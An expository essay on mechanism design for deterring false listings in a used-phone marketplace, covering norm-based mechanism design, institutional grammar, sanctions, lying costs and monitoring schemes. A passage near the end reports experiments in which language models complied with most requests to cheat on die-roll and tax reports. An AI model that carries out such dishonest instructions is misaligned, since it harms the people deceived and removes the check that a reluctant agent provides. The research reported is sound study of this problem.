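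If the phone's own software sends a battery reading to the platform, the platform can reject any listing that contradicts it. But then the platform could fill in the grade itself without asking the seller. Regimentation therefore guarantees honest reports mainly when the platform doesn't need them. Enforcement is less demanding because the platform needs evidence about only some listings and can gather it after the sale.

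Grossi and colleagues also describe an arrangement between the two, in which an action stands only if its result turns out to be acceptable. In their example, a tax authority checks three years after someone leaves the country whether they have come back, and if so cancels the consequences of leaving. A marketplace might likewise hold the buyer's payment for a week and reverse the sale if the battery is worse than described. This protects the buyer, but a reversal on its own is a weak deterrent. A seller has nothing to lose by lying, because she keeps the extra $40 if nobody notices and only has the sale reversed if somebody does.

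Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), note that a designer can also regiment a norm for software agents by building it into their decision-making. A company that programs all the agents in its warehouse can do this, but a marketplace where each seller brings her own agent can't.

### Norm-based mechanism design

Bulling and Dastani (2011), in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, developed a mathematical framework that lets a designer check in advance whether a set of norms and sanctions will work. It combines the programmer's explicit rules with the economist's question about what self-interested agents will do. Their longer paper, *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016), expands the framework and provides a language for writing such systems as working programs.

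They represent the environment as a concurrent game structure, a set of states that each list the facts true at that moment, such as "A's listing is false". At every step, all the agents choose an action at the same time, and the combination determines the next state. Some combinations are available only if certain facts hold. An agent's strategy assigns an action to each state, regardless of how the system got there. Once every agent has a strategy, the system follows a single infinite path through the states.

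The designer then adds two kinds of rules. A counts-as rule turns ordinary facts into a violation. In one of Bulling and Dastani's examples, "the car is parked" and "the driver has not paid" together count as a parking violation. A sanction rule turns the violation into new facts, such as a €50 fine. The system applies the rules to a state by finding all the violations in it, then adding or deleting the facts that the sanctions specify.

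Changing the facts can make a path less attractive to an agent that dislikes fines, and it can change which actions are available. Suspending a seller, for example, deletes the fact "her account is active", without which she can't post a listing. A norm can also make new actions available, whereas in the earlier work that Bulling and Dastani build on, norms only remove them.

In the paper's worked example, a rule written as a sanction makes the unwanted outcome impossible. Two agents each show heads or tails. In one version, both want to show different sides, and the designer wants to prevent this. The sanction deletes one of the facts that would be true after a mismatch. No action leads to the altered state, so the agents can't mismatch.

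Agents' preferences are about whole paths, not single states. Bulling and Dastani write them in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Each agent has an ordered list of statements with a number beside each, and its payoff is the number beside the first statement that is true of the path. In the invented market, seller A's list might be:

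1. A eventually lies, B never lies, and A never pays a fine: 6
2. Neither seller ever lies: 4
3. Both eventually lie, and A never pays a fine: 2
4. B eventually lies, and A never does: 1
5. Anything else: 0

Seller B has the same list with the names swapped. If one rule makes every lie a violation, another attaches a fine to every violation, and the fine takes effect as it does in the station program, then a seller who lies falls to the bottom of her list and earns 0. An honest seller earns 4 or 1, depending on what her rival does. Honesty is the better choice either way, so the only equilibrium is for both to be honest.

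Finally, the designer states which paths are acceptable for each combination of preferences the agents might have. A set of norms implements the desired behaviour if, for each of those combinations, *every* equilibrium of the modified game produces an acceptable path.

This test is demanding because it applies to every equilibrium. In the invented market, an expected fine of exactly 2 makes honesty a dominant strategy but fails the test, because an equilibrium with one liar remains. The liar earns 4 whether she lies or not, and her honest rival would drop from 1 to 0 by lying too. An expected fine slightly above 2 removes this equilibrium. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2021), which uses subsidies instead of norms, distinguishes strong implementation, in which every equilibrium is acceptable, from weak implementation, in which at least one is. A platform worried about deception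 has good reason to want strong implementation, because under weak implementation its sellers may settle on an equilibrium in which they lie.

But the test can also be too easy to pass, because a game with no equilibrium passes automatically. Suppose an inspector wants to check only liars, and a seller wants to lie only when nobody is checking. If she lies, he checks, so she switches to telling the truth, but then he stops checking and she lies again. In Bulling and Dastani's model, neither of them can choose at random, so there is no equilibrium. Any set of norms that leaves the game without an equilibrium passes the test, although the model gives no reason to expect honesty.

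### How hard is it to check a set of norms?

Checking whether a given set of norms works means showing that *for every* combination of strategies, either the resulting path is acceptable or *there exists* an agent who would gain by switching strategies. The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by how many of these alternating conditions they contain, and this problem, with two, is at the second level. Bulling and Dastani prove that it is Π₂ᴾ-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in its class.

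Deciding whether any suitable set of norms exists is harder than checking a given set. The designer asks whether *there exists* a set of norms such that, *for every* combination of strategies, either the path is acceptable or *there exists* an agent who would gain by switching. The first "there exists" makes the problem Σ₃ᴾ-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

No known method solves either problem quickly in all cases. If each seller chooses between honesty and lying, two sellers produce four combinations to check, and thirty produce more than a billion. But these results describe the worst case, and many real rulebooks may be much easier to check.

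Other models of this kind are harder still. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) reports that when agents have goals in full linear temporal logic, checking whether a property holds in some equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means the time required can grow as an exponential of an exponential. Bulling and Dastani's problem is easier partly because strategies in their model depend only on the current state, so a computer can write one out and check it quickly.

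That simplification matters for deception because a seller may deal honestly until she has fifty good reviews and then start lying. The model can represent her plan only if each state records how many reviews she has, which multiplies the number of states. The Journal of Applied Logics article describes the same trade-off for norms, which become harder to verify as they become more expressive.

### Known preferences, perfect monitoring and free enforcement

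In Bulling and Dastani's framework, the designer can list the possible combinations of preferences and find norms that work for all of them, without knowing exactly what the agents want. But the guarantee doesn't cover agents whose preferences aren't on the list, such as the seller who plans to abandon her account. Unlike an auction, the framework also gives agents no reason to reveal their preferences.

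The framework also gives the designer too much power over what agents care about. Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that because norms and preferences refer to the same facts, norms can steer agents in almost any direction. They suggest limiting the facts that norms may change, which would be more realistic because a platform, for example, can take the balance in a seller's account but not her car.

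Monitoring is a bigger problem for honesty. The natural rule against false listings is violated when an item is listed as like new but its battery is worn. In the model, the system applies this rule to the true state of the world, but on a real marketplace the battery's condition is the seller's private information. The station program likewise assumes that its system observes every action, and every violation that has a sanction rule brings that sanction.

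A real platform has to write its rule in terms of evidence, such as a "like new" listing and a buyer's test that shows a worn battery. A seller can then lie safely to buyers who never run the test, and she may pay a fine for damage a buyer caused. The 2011 model has no probabilities to represent these mistakes, so the designer has to estimate the error rates separately and calculate the expected fine from them.

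Enforcement is also free in the model, and the rules take effect without the enforcers and information-gathering that Hurwicz says a mechanism needs. In the invented market, the sellers' combined profit rises from 4 to 8 a month when they all switch from lying to honesty. Inspections that cost more than 4 a month are worthwhile only if buyers benefit as well.

Grossi and colleagues model the enforcer as a player who chooses whether to punish or reward. This raises Juvenal's question of who guards the guards, and the chain of guards ends only at a level where violations are impossible or sanctions are automatic. Hurwicz gives the example of a device in some car parks that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. It needs no guard, but it punishes drivers who take the wrong exit by mistake as well as those who cheat.

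Whether a mechanism can work depends partly on the values of the society that adopts it. Even a well-funded system may fail if too few people support its rules. Hurwicz suggests that Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, was never effectively enforced for this kind of reason.

### Writing a rule against false listings

Before anyone can enforce a rule, they have to know what it covers. Crawford and Ostrom (1995), in *A Grammar of Institutions*, proposed a standard way to break rules into parts, which researchers now call the institutional grammar. A complete rule has five components. For false listings, they might be:

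| Component | Question | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Who? | A seller of a used phone |
| Deontic | Must, may or must not? | must not |
| Aim | Do what? | give the phone a better grade than it deserves |
| Condition | When? | when she lists it and knows its true state, |
| Or else | What happens otherwise? | or else the platform refunds the buyer and charges her $400. |

Writing the rule out like this shows choices that "Describe your goods truthfully" leaves out. The words "knows its true state" limit the rule to deception, but the platform then has to prove what the seller knew. Without those words, the rule is easier to enforce but also punishes honest mistakes.

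Whom a rule applies to matters when a program writes the listing. Noriega and colleagues argue that if a software agent represents a person, the rule applies to the person, who must bear the consequences. Similarly, they say, a business owner who uses an accountant to prepare a government filing is still responsible for it, unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy.

The rule also depends on definitions. *IG Parser* (2025) describes software for coding rules in a revised version of the grammar. The paper separates regulative statements, which tell people what they may or must do, from constitutive statements, which establish what things are. The platform might add a constitutive statement that a battery counts as worn if it holds less than 80% of its original charge. Without that definition, a seller accused of giving a false grade can argue about what the grade means.

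Crawford and Ostrom reserve the word "rule" for statements with all five components. They call a statement without the "or else" a norm, which is a narrower use of the word than the one here. A statement that also lacks the "must not" is a shared strategy, such as "sellers grade their phones accurately", which describes what people do without requiring it.

*Institutional AI* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. A prompt that tells a selling program to be truthful contains an instruction but no formal "or else". The paper proposes adding one with a "governance graph", which contains published rules, a way to detect violations, and a sanction for each violation. Because the grammar describes outward behaviour, the same rule can apply to a language model or a much simpler program.

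The line between norms and rules is less clear in practice. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a critique of the original scheme, argues that some "or else" can always be assumed except where people act from routine. For example, a marketplace might have no written penalty for vague listings, but buyers may still avoid a seller who posts them.

### Kinds of sanction

Nardin and colleagues classify sanctions by six features: their purpose, whether a recognised authority issues them, whether people impose them on themselves or on others, whether they affect the target directly or through third parties, whether they are penalties or rewards, and whether the target notices them. They illustrate the classification with an invented electricity market, in which a regulator may fine a power company 1% to 5% of its monthly profit for an interruption in supply.

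A fine is a formal, direct penalty. The designer can set it high enough to meet the deterrence condition, though it works only on someone who can pay. A bad review is an informal, indirect penalty that costs the seller nothing at the time but can drive away future buyers. Its effect depends on how much she expects to sell and on whether others believe the reviewer.

In the electricity market, the regulator can suspend a broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days. Nardin and colleagues call this incapacitation, and unlike regimentation it is temporary. It prevents violations even by someone whom penalties don't deter, as long as she can't come back under another name. Guidance aims to help people comply, for instance by advising a seller to test her batteries. It can help a seller who grades phones badly, but it does little about one who knows the grade is false.

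People can also impose sanctions without telling the target. A buyer may quietly decide never to deal again with a seller who posted a false listing, which protects the buyer from retaliation. But the seller may not connect the lost sale with her listing, and then she has no reason to change.

Enforcers may also choose to do nothing. In the electricity market, three neighbours agree to sell solar power together but miss their target because one of them, Mary, failed to maintain her panel. John overlooks the lapse because she has been reliable before, while Joseph, who has never dealt with her, warns others about her. Nardin and colleagues want systems to allow this kind of judgement, which spares people who make honest mistakes.

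But discretion can weaken deterrence. Nardin and colleagues cite experiments in which people deciding whether to punish someone considered how valuable that person was to them as well as how serious the offence was. A platform might likewise be lenient with its most profitable sellers. If those sellers know this, they will expect a lower risk of being punished for lying than the written rule suggests.

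Guilt is the only sanction that doesn't depend on someone else discovering the violation. Nardin and colleagues classify it as an informal penalty that people impose on themselves.

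## How much does people's dislike of lying help, and can fines weaken it?

Some sellers would admit that the phone's battery is worn even if nobody could ever find out, because they would feel bad about lying. Economists model this as a lying cost, the loss a person feels from lying itself, apart from any penalty. A seller who would lie for $26 but not for $24 has a lying cost of about $25. If *L* is the lying cost, an agent who goes by average results stays honest when

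*pS* + *L* ≥ *g*.

With a lying cost *L* of $25 and a gain of $40, the expected sanction has to cover only the remaining $15. A platform that catches one false listing in ten can therefore deter this seller with a sanction of $150 instead of $400. But this assumes that *L* stays the same when the platform introduces the sanction. A seller who thought lying was wrong might start to see it as something she can pay for.

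### Rules that ordinary incentives can't implement

A lying cost of less than a cent can be enough to keep people honest when several people know the facts and only the designer doesn't. Suppose three partners, Dina, Eli and Fay, refurbish a phone and sell it for $240. Their contract gives $160 to whoever did the repair and $40 to each of the others. All three know that Dina did it, but the platform that divides the money does not.

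The contract is a social choice rule, which prescribes the outcome for each possible state of the world. A mechanism *Nash-implements* a rule if, in every state, its equilibria produce the outcomes that the rule prescribes and no others. As in Bulling and Dastani's framework, a mechanism fails if even one equilibrium produces a different outcome.

In work that first circulated in 1977, the economist Eric Maskin found that every such rule must meet a condition called Maskin monotonicity. If the rule prescribes outcome *a* in one state but not in another, then some person must like *a* at least as much as some other outcome *b* in the first state, but prefer *b* to *a* in the second.

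The partners' contract fails this condition. Each partner wants as much money as possible no matter who did the repair, so their rankings of the possible payouts are the same in every state. Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium that pays Dina $160 when she did the repair. The partners have the same moves and preferences when Eli did it, so the same strategies are still an equilibrium and would pay Dina for Eli's work.

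Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, point out how restrictive the condition can be. If people might have any preferences, a rule that picks one outcome for each set of preferences satisfies the condition only if it picks the same outcome for every set.

### One slightly honest partner

Dutta and Sen then add a very weak preference for honesty. A partially honest person prefers to report the truth whenever doing so leaves her at least as well off as lying would, but she would still lie for even a tiny gain.

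Dutta and Sen prove that if there are at least three people and at least one of them is partially honest, every rule that satisfies a condition called no veto power has a mechanism that Nash-implements it. The condition requires the rule to allow any outcome that everyone, or all but one person, ranks first. The contract satisfies it because each partner most wants to keep the whole $240, so no two of them rank the same outcome first. In their model a state describes people's preferences, but the argument also works for a fact such as who repaired the phone.

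In their mechanism, each partner writes down three things: who did the repair, how to divide the money, and a whole number. If at least two partners name the same person and the division the contract gives for that person, the platform divides the money that way. Otherwise, whoever wrote the highest number gets the division she asked for.

If all three name Dina, she gets $160. Nobody can change this alone, since the other two still agree, so honesty is an equilibrium. For the same reason, with ordinary self-interested partners, it is also an equilibrium for all three to lie and name Eli. Eli then gets the $160, and Dina can't get her money by being the only one to tell the truth.

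Suppose Fay is partially honest. She gets $40 whether she names Eli or Dina, because the other two have already settled the outcome, so she tells the truth and names Dina. The unanimous lie is therefore no longer an equilibrium. The new situation isn't one either, because only Dina and Eli still agree, and either of them can break the agreement, write a huge number and claim all $240. Any other set of lies involves a disagreement that lets somebody do the same, so the only stable outcome is the one in the contract.

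Such a slight dislike of lying has this effect because, under the mechanism, one person's report doesn't affect the money when the others all agree, so even the faintest preference can decide what she writes. This dislike also supplies the change in preferences that Maskin's condition requires. What Fay would rather say depends on who did the repair, although nobody's wish for money does. Kartik and Tercieux, in *Implementation with Evidence*, reach a similar conclusion by treating reports as evidence that may be easier to give in some states than in others.

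The platform doesn't need to know which partner is honest. Dutta and Sen also show that the result holds if one particular person has any positive probability of being partially honest. But with two people, restrictions on the rule remain even if both are partially honest.

### A simpler mechanism

The most serious objection to applying Dutta and Sen's main model to a used-phone market is that it assumes complete information, meaning that everyone except the designer knows the true state. The seller of a phone with a hidden fault is often the only person who knows about it. Nobody else can then contradict her, and a preference for honesty too weak to outweigh a one-cent gain won't stop her from lying for $40.

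The numbers are also artificial. They get rid of bad equilibria because there is no highest number, so partners who disagree can always outbid one another. As in the game between the inspector and the seller, the absence of an equilibrium gives no reason to expect honesty. *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information* reports the common objection that hardly anyone seems to use a related family of mechanisms, in which people move in turn.

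Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, answer the second objection with a mechanism that needs no numbers and only two people. Suppose a courier tests the phone's battery when he collects it, so he and the seller both know its condition. Each reports "good" or "worn" to the platform. The seller's report alone sets the price, $240 for a good phone and $200 for a worn one. If the two reports differ, the platform fines the seller $50. The courier gets the same fee whatever he says. If the phone is worn, the seller receives:

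| Seller's report | Courier reports "worn" | Courier reports "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "Worn" | $200 | $150 |
| "Good" | $190 | $240 |

The courier has no money at stake, so even a tiny preference for honesty leads him to report "worn" whatever the seller does. The seller can work this out, so she does best by reporting "worn" too. The fine has to be more than $40, but she never pays it. This result takes only two steps of reasoning, unlike an equilibrium in which each person is honest only because the others are.

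The general version requires what Kartik and colleagues call separable punishment: the designer can hurt one person without affecting the other. This is easy with money. But the courier's indifference also makes him easy to bribe if the seller can reach him. A false "good" from both of them is worth $40 to her, and a courier whose lying cost is one cent will accept a two-cent bribe. The mechanism withstands bribery only if the courier's lying cost is more than the seller is willing to pay.

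Kartik and colleagues also note that a person may care about reporting his own preferences truthfully but not somebody else's. If so, a courier might feel little discomfort about misdescribing a stranger's phone. An earlier version of their paper extends the mechanism to some cases of incomplete information, but only where no single person has information that the others lack. When only the seller knows about a fault, it matters how strongly she dislikes lying.

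### How much do people dislike lying?

Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, measured people's willingness to lie with a game. A sender knows how much money she and a receiver would each get from two options, A and B. The receiver must choose between them without knowing the payoffs. The sender tells him, truthfully or not, which option would earn him more. If she lies and he believes her, she gets more money and he gets less.

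Gneezy varied the stakes. He also had other people choose directly between the same payoffs, to see how many would take the money if they didn't have to lie for it.

| Sender's gain | Receiver's loss | Lied for the gain | Took the gain when no lie was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

People lied less when the lie would hurt the receiver more, and more when they had more to gain. But in every row, far fewer people lied than took the same money openly. Dividing one column by the other suggests that 40% to 58% of the people willing to take the money would also lie to get it.

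These ratios don't vary much, which can be read in two ways. People's dislike of lying may range widely in strength, so that a modest fine would make some of them honest. Or, as Hurkens and Kartik argued in 2009, perhaps some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. If so, the people who need deterring have almost no dislike of lying. A platform then can't use a smaller sanction and rely on the seller's conscience to offset the rest of the gain, so the sanction has to be the full $400.

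The die-roll task gives some support to the first reading. In Fischbacher and Heusi's original version (2008), people rolled a die in private and reported the result. A report of one to five paid that many Swiss francs, and a six paid nothing. The experimenters couldn't tell whether any individual lied, but they knew how often each number should come up. Nobody has a financial reason to claim a six, so the people who report one are presumably honest, and honest people roll a six a sixth of the time. About 6.4% of participants reported a six, and multiplying by six gives an estimate of 39% who were fully honest. About 20% lied as much as they could. Many others seem to have lied a little, for example by reporting a four, which paid well without looking suspicious. People who lied but didn't claim the full five francs seem to have been weighing something against the money.

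In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined 90 studies of this type, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This share barely changed when experimenters raised the stakes as much as 500-fold. Abeler and colleagues then ran further experiments to compare explanations, and concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. Wanting to look honest helps explain the partial liars, since a claim to have rolled the best number is the easiest to doubt.

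The three-quarters average may not hold in a market. A few sellers who lie without hesitation can post a large share of the listings, and a market where lying pays is likely to attract such sellers. Participants who lie in these tasks also mostly take money from an experimenter, who may seem less of a victim than a buyer would.

### Fines for dishonest advisers

*Would I lie to you?* (Cardak, Neelim and colleagues, 2017) directly tested fines for lying. The experiment paired 160 participants at Monash University in Australia as advisers and clients. Conditions had a 25% chance of being good and were otherwise bad. The adviser learned which they were and told the client, truthfully or not, that they were good or bad. The client then decided whether to follow the advice.

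An adviser could gain by lying when conditions were bad. She earned 30 points if she admitted this. If she said conditions were good and the client believed her, she earned 70 points and the client got nothing. If the client didn't believe her, she earned 20. Five points were worth one Australian dollar. In some rounds, an adviser whose lie succeeded also faced a fine. Cardak and colleagues later recruited 66 new participants for two versions that lowered the payoff from a successful lie without mentioning a penalty.

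| Consequence of a successful lie | Average cost in points | Advisers who lied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59% |
| Certain fine of 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 10% chance of a fine of 50 | 5 | 29% |
| 50% chance of a fine of 50 | 25 | 24% |
| Payoff lower by 5, no mention of a penalty | 5 | 49% |
| Payoff lower by 25, no mention of a penalty | 25 | 33% |

A large fine halved the rate of lying even when the chance of being fined was only 10%, while a small, certain fine with the same average cost had no clear effect. Raising the chance of the large fine to 50% made little further difference. Becker, by contrast, reported that people with judicial experience thought the chance of conviction mattered more than the severity of punishment. But each large-fine group had only about 40 advisers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of extra monitoring.

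None of the fines satisfied the deterrence condition. Cardak and colleagues asked advisers how many clients they expected to follow a report of "good". Based on the average answers, a lie still earned about 15 points more than honesty with the unlikely large fine, and about 5 points more with the likely one. If advisers had only maximised their average earnings, they would all have kept lying.

Standard game theory also wrongly predicted that fines would not reduce lying. In the equilibrium that Cardak and colleagues calculated, advisers lie in 4/9 of the bad cases, with or without fines. In theory, clients follow advice more often when lying is fined, so a lie is more likely to succeed, which cancels the deterrent. Clients did become more trusting, with 49% following a report of "good" when there was no fine and about 70% when the fines were large. But advisers underestimated this rise in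 trust and lied less.

Cardak and colleagues suggest that large fines also activate a norm by signalling that lying is wrong. Their evidence is that 29% of advisers lied when they faced a small chance of a large fine, compared with 49% when a successful lie just paid 5 points less. They attribute to the norm two-thirds of the total effect of the large fine when it was unlikely, and about a quarter when it was likely.

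This is weaker evidence than it looks. The first difference falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the second (24% against 33%) could easily be chance. The comparison also changes both the wording and the risk. With the fine, the adviser might lose 50 points, while the lower payoff is a sure loss of 5. People who dislike risk would avoid the fine even if the word "penalty" meant nothing to them. Cardak and colleagues' comparisons among the fines held up when they adjusted for a measure of risk aversion, but that doesn't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the gamble.

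The small, certain fine is best compared with the payoff that is lower by 5, because the money is identical and only the wording differs. Advisers lied at almost the same rate in both cases, so calling a small loss a penalty neither strengthened nor weakened their dislike of lying.

### The fine that raised lateness

The best-known evidence that fines can backfire comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of day-care centres in Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, and a teacher had to stay behind. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late arrivals for four weeks, then had some of the centres fine parents 10 shekels (a little under $3) for being more than ten minutes late. Over the twelve weeks of the fine, lateness roughly doubled at those centres, and it didn't come back down after they dropped the fine.

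*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, a later attempt to replicate the study with surveys, summarises the usual explanation: before the fine, parents felt they shouldn't impose on the teacher, but the fine turned the extra time into a service with a low price. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that the contract was incomplete, and that parents learned from the fine how the centre would respond to lateness. Nobody had told them beforehand, and some may have feared worse than a $3 charge. Either explanation could explain why the lateness continued after the fine ended, since parents couldn't easily forget that the teacher's time had been for sale or that the centre's response was mild.

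A fine could reduce a seller's lying cost in the same way. Suppose her lying cost is $45, so she won't lie to gain $40. The platform introduces a $100 fine and catches one false listing in ten, which adds an expected cost of $10. If she now sees the fine as the price of a false listing and her lying cost falls to $20, the total is only $30, and she starts to lie. In general, a fine helps only if the expected sanction is larger than the drop in lying cost it causes.

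But fines are less likely to have this effect on lying than on lateness. The teacher can see when a late parent arrives, so both can reasonably treat the extra half-hour as something he has bought. Permission to deceive a buyer can't be sold openly in the same way. If a platform sold sellers the right to write "like new" on worn phones, buyers would soon stop believing the phrase, and the right would be worthless. A lie also harms someone who hasn't agreed to the harm and usually doesn't know about it.

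A seller could still privately treat an occasional fine as a business expense, because her buyers don't see her reasoning. Cardak and colleagues suspect something like this with the small fine in their adviser experiment, which was 5 points when a successful lie could gain 40. The day-care study shows that a fine can weaken a norm, but lying didn't rise when Cardak and colleagues introduced theirs.

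### Delegating the lie to a machine

People's dislike of lying can also weaken without any fine. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. The study used the die-roll task with ten rolls, and participants earned one cent for each point they reported. Other researchers have found that cheating in this task predicts dodging fares on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

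In the first study, 597 people either reported their own die rolls or handed the job to a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote an explicit rule for each roll, such as "if it's a two, report a six". Others chose whether to train the machine on a set of example reports that was honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

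| How the rolls were reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a machine following explicit rules | about 75% |
| By a machine trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| By a machine with a goal set on a dial | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Honesty among them followed almost the same pattern. The pattern can't just result from dishonest people choosing the vaguer methods, because the first study assigned people to conditions at random.

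Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid lying partly to avoid seeing themselves as liars. That is easier when they turn a dial towards profit and leave the details to the machine than when they write "if it's a two, report a six". In terms of the deterrence condition, the gain *g* is the same and there is no sanction in either case, but *L* is smaller with the dial. Part of the effect may instead come from the dial presenting profit as a legitimate aim. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with different labels, though both versions mentioned profit. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents over ten rolls, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how honest people would be with $40 at stake.

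Written instructions, like those people give to chatbots, produced less cheating than the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine. They said they had asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they didn't ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

The difference came from how the agents responded to requests to cheat. Köbis and colleagues paid 975 people to comply with the instructions, but when asked to cheat as much as possible, most refused and reported honestly, which cost them money. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. A person who hires someone else to lie has to overcome both their own reluctance and the other person's. Delegating to these models removed most of the protection that the other person's reluctance provides. The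 models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may comply at different rates.

In a separate study that used a tax task instead of dice, participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. Participants did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human agents in this study, telling machines to declare 83% of the income on average and human agents 85%. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, while machines complied with about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

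Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity reduced lying less than a ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best when placed at the end of the user's message. But such a rule has to name the particular lie, which is difficult for a company whose model does thousands of jobs. People may also avoid an honest agent by choosing a dishonest one. In a supplementary study, participants who could see how agents had reported in the past preferred the dishonest ones, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

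### When fines and norms work together

Suppose that out of 100 phone sellers, 70 have a lying cost of $45 and 30 have none. With no fine, the 30 lie for the $40 gain and the 70 don't. Now suppose, pessimistically, that any fine cuts the 70 sellers' lying cost to $20. The result depends on the expected fine:

| Expected fine | Sellers who lie |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| $10 | 100 |
| $30 | 30 |
| $40 or more | 0 |

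In the second row, the fine leads honest sellers to start lying without deterring the others. In the third row, it only offsets the damage it does. An expected fine of $40 deters everyone, because it is enough to stop even sellers who don't mind lying. If fines don't affect people's dislike of lying, every row has at most 30 liars, and a small fine is useless but harmless. The adviser experiment fits this assumption better, but each participant played only three rounds, for small sums. If a fine does weaken the norm on a platform, dropping the fine may not restore it.

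Large sanctions are therefore safer than small ones, as long as sellers can pay them and investigators seldom punish the innocent. They may also raise *L*, if Cardak and colleagues are right that people take a large fine as a sign that the act is wrong. A platform that can't collect a large fine could instead suspend sellers who post false listings, since a suspension is harder to mistake for a fee.

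The platform can also preserve the lying cost by how it asks for information. If a form makes the seller type in the battery's capacity and confirm it herself, she can't easily pretend that she isn't lying. A tool that writes the listing for her, with a setting for "best price", gives her the same excuse as the dial. If the platform then fines her for what the tool wrote, she may feel unlucky rather than guilty, and the fine will have to deter lying on its own.

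## Who reports violations, and why would the reports be honest?

Fines and suspensions work only if somebody notices the false listing. Suppose the platform can't afford inspectors, so it asks sellers to check one another's listings and pays a reward for every violation they find. This leads to the same cycle as the game between inspector and seller. Once everyone is honest, checkers earn nothing and stop looking, so lying becomes profitable again.

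Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma. It is a particular problem for blockchains, shared records that no single party controls, because they depend on participants checking one another's work. *opML* (2024), a proposal for running machine-learning models through a blockchain, calculates when checking is worthwhile. A checker who pays *c* per check, earns *R* for catching a cheat and loses *L* for missing one should check only if the chance of cheating is at least *c*/(*R* + *L*). With a $2 check, a $30 reward and a $10 loss, the threshold is 5%, so sellers who cheat 4% of the time face no checks.

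Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove in *It Takes Two* that a bigger reward can't solve the problem completely. Their theorem covers checks that cost something, give a yes-or-no result, and always pass honest work. Checkers keep checking only if there is something to find, so under these conditions no payment scheme has an equilibrium in which workers are always honest and checkers always check. Raising the reward lowers the rate of unchecked cheating, but never to zero.

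### Planted violations

One solution is for the platform to supply the violations itself. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) describes Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. Only Bob will know whether they match. If Ann pays him a bonus for reporting a shortfall, or for reporting a match, he will make that report without counting. If she pays him the same amount whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie or to count.

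Rahman suggests that Ann sometimes take money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a shortfall, and on other nights only if he reports a match. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly tests baggage inspectors by adding images of bombs to their screens, and police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers hand them in.

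Suppose the platform plants one false listing among every ten that an inspector sees. It pays him $10 for spotting a plant and $1.11 for passing one of the others. He earns an average of $2 per listing if he checks them all and $1 if he always gives the same answer, so checking is worthwhile if it costs him less than $1 per listing. If the platform plants only one in a hundred, the reward for spotting it has to rise to $100.

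The inspector earns nothing for reporting a false listing that the platform didn't plant, because the platform expects him to pass it. He reports it anyway because he can't tell it from a planted one.

The scheme fails if somebody tells a checker which listings are planted. It also needs a trusted person who knows the answers, and Zhao and colleagues point out that a fully decentralised system has no such person. They combine planted errors with peer prediction, which scores checkers against one another. If the other checkers are honest, an honest checker at least covers her costs on average, and one who reports without checking can't expect to gain. They reject Kong's determinant rule for this purpose because, under it, a checker who reverses every answer earns as much as an honest one.

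### Paying checkers with tokens

*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) shows how members of a community can check one another without planted violations, fines or outside money. Its mechanisms don't use fines because members of an open system can escape them by leaving and rejoining under another name.

Alechina and colleagues give the example of a website that forbids copyrighted images and abusive comments. A phone marketplace might similarly forbid sellers from presenting a photograph from another website as a picture of their own phone. Alechina and colleagues assume that anyone who checks will find the violation and can prove it, for example by linking to the original photograph. Others must be able to confirm the proof quickly.

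Suppose that 20% of listings break this rule by accident, because some sellers misunderstand it. With a volunteering threshold of five tokens, the mechanism works like this:

1. A seller who wants to post a listing gives one token to a random member who has fewer than ten.
2. She asks for a checker. Every other member with fewer than five tokens volunteers, and the system picks one at random.
3. If the listing follows the rule, it goes live and the checker gets nothing.
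4. If it breaks the rule, the system discards it, and a random member with at least five tokens gives the checker five.

A checker finds a violation one time in five and earns five tokens for it, so a check earns one token on average, which is also the price of posting. In general, if a fraction *b* of listings break the rule, the reward for finding a violation is 1/*b* tokens.

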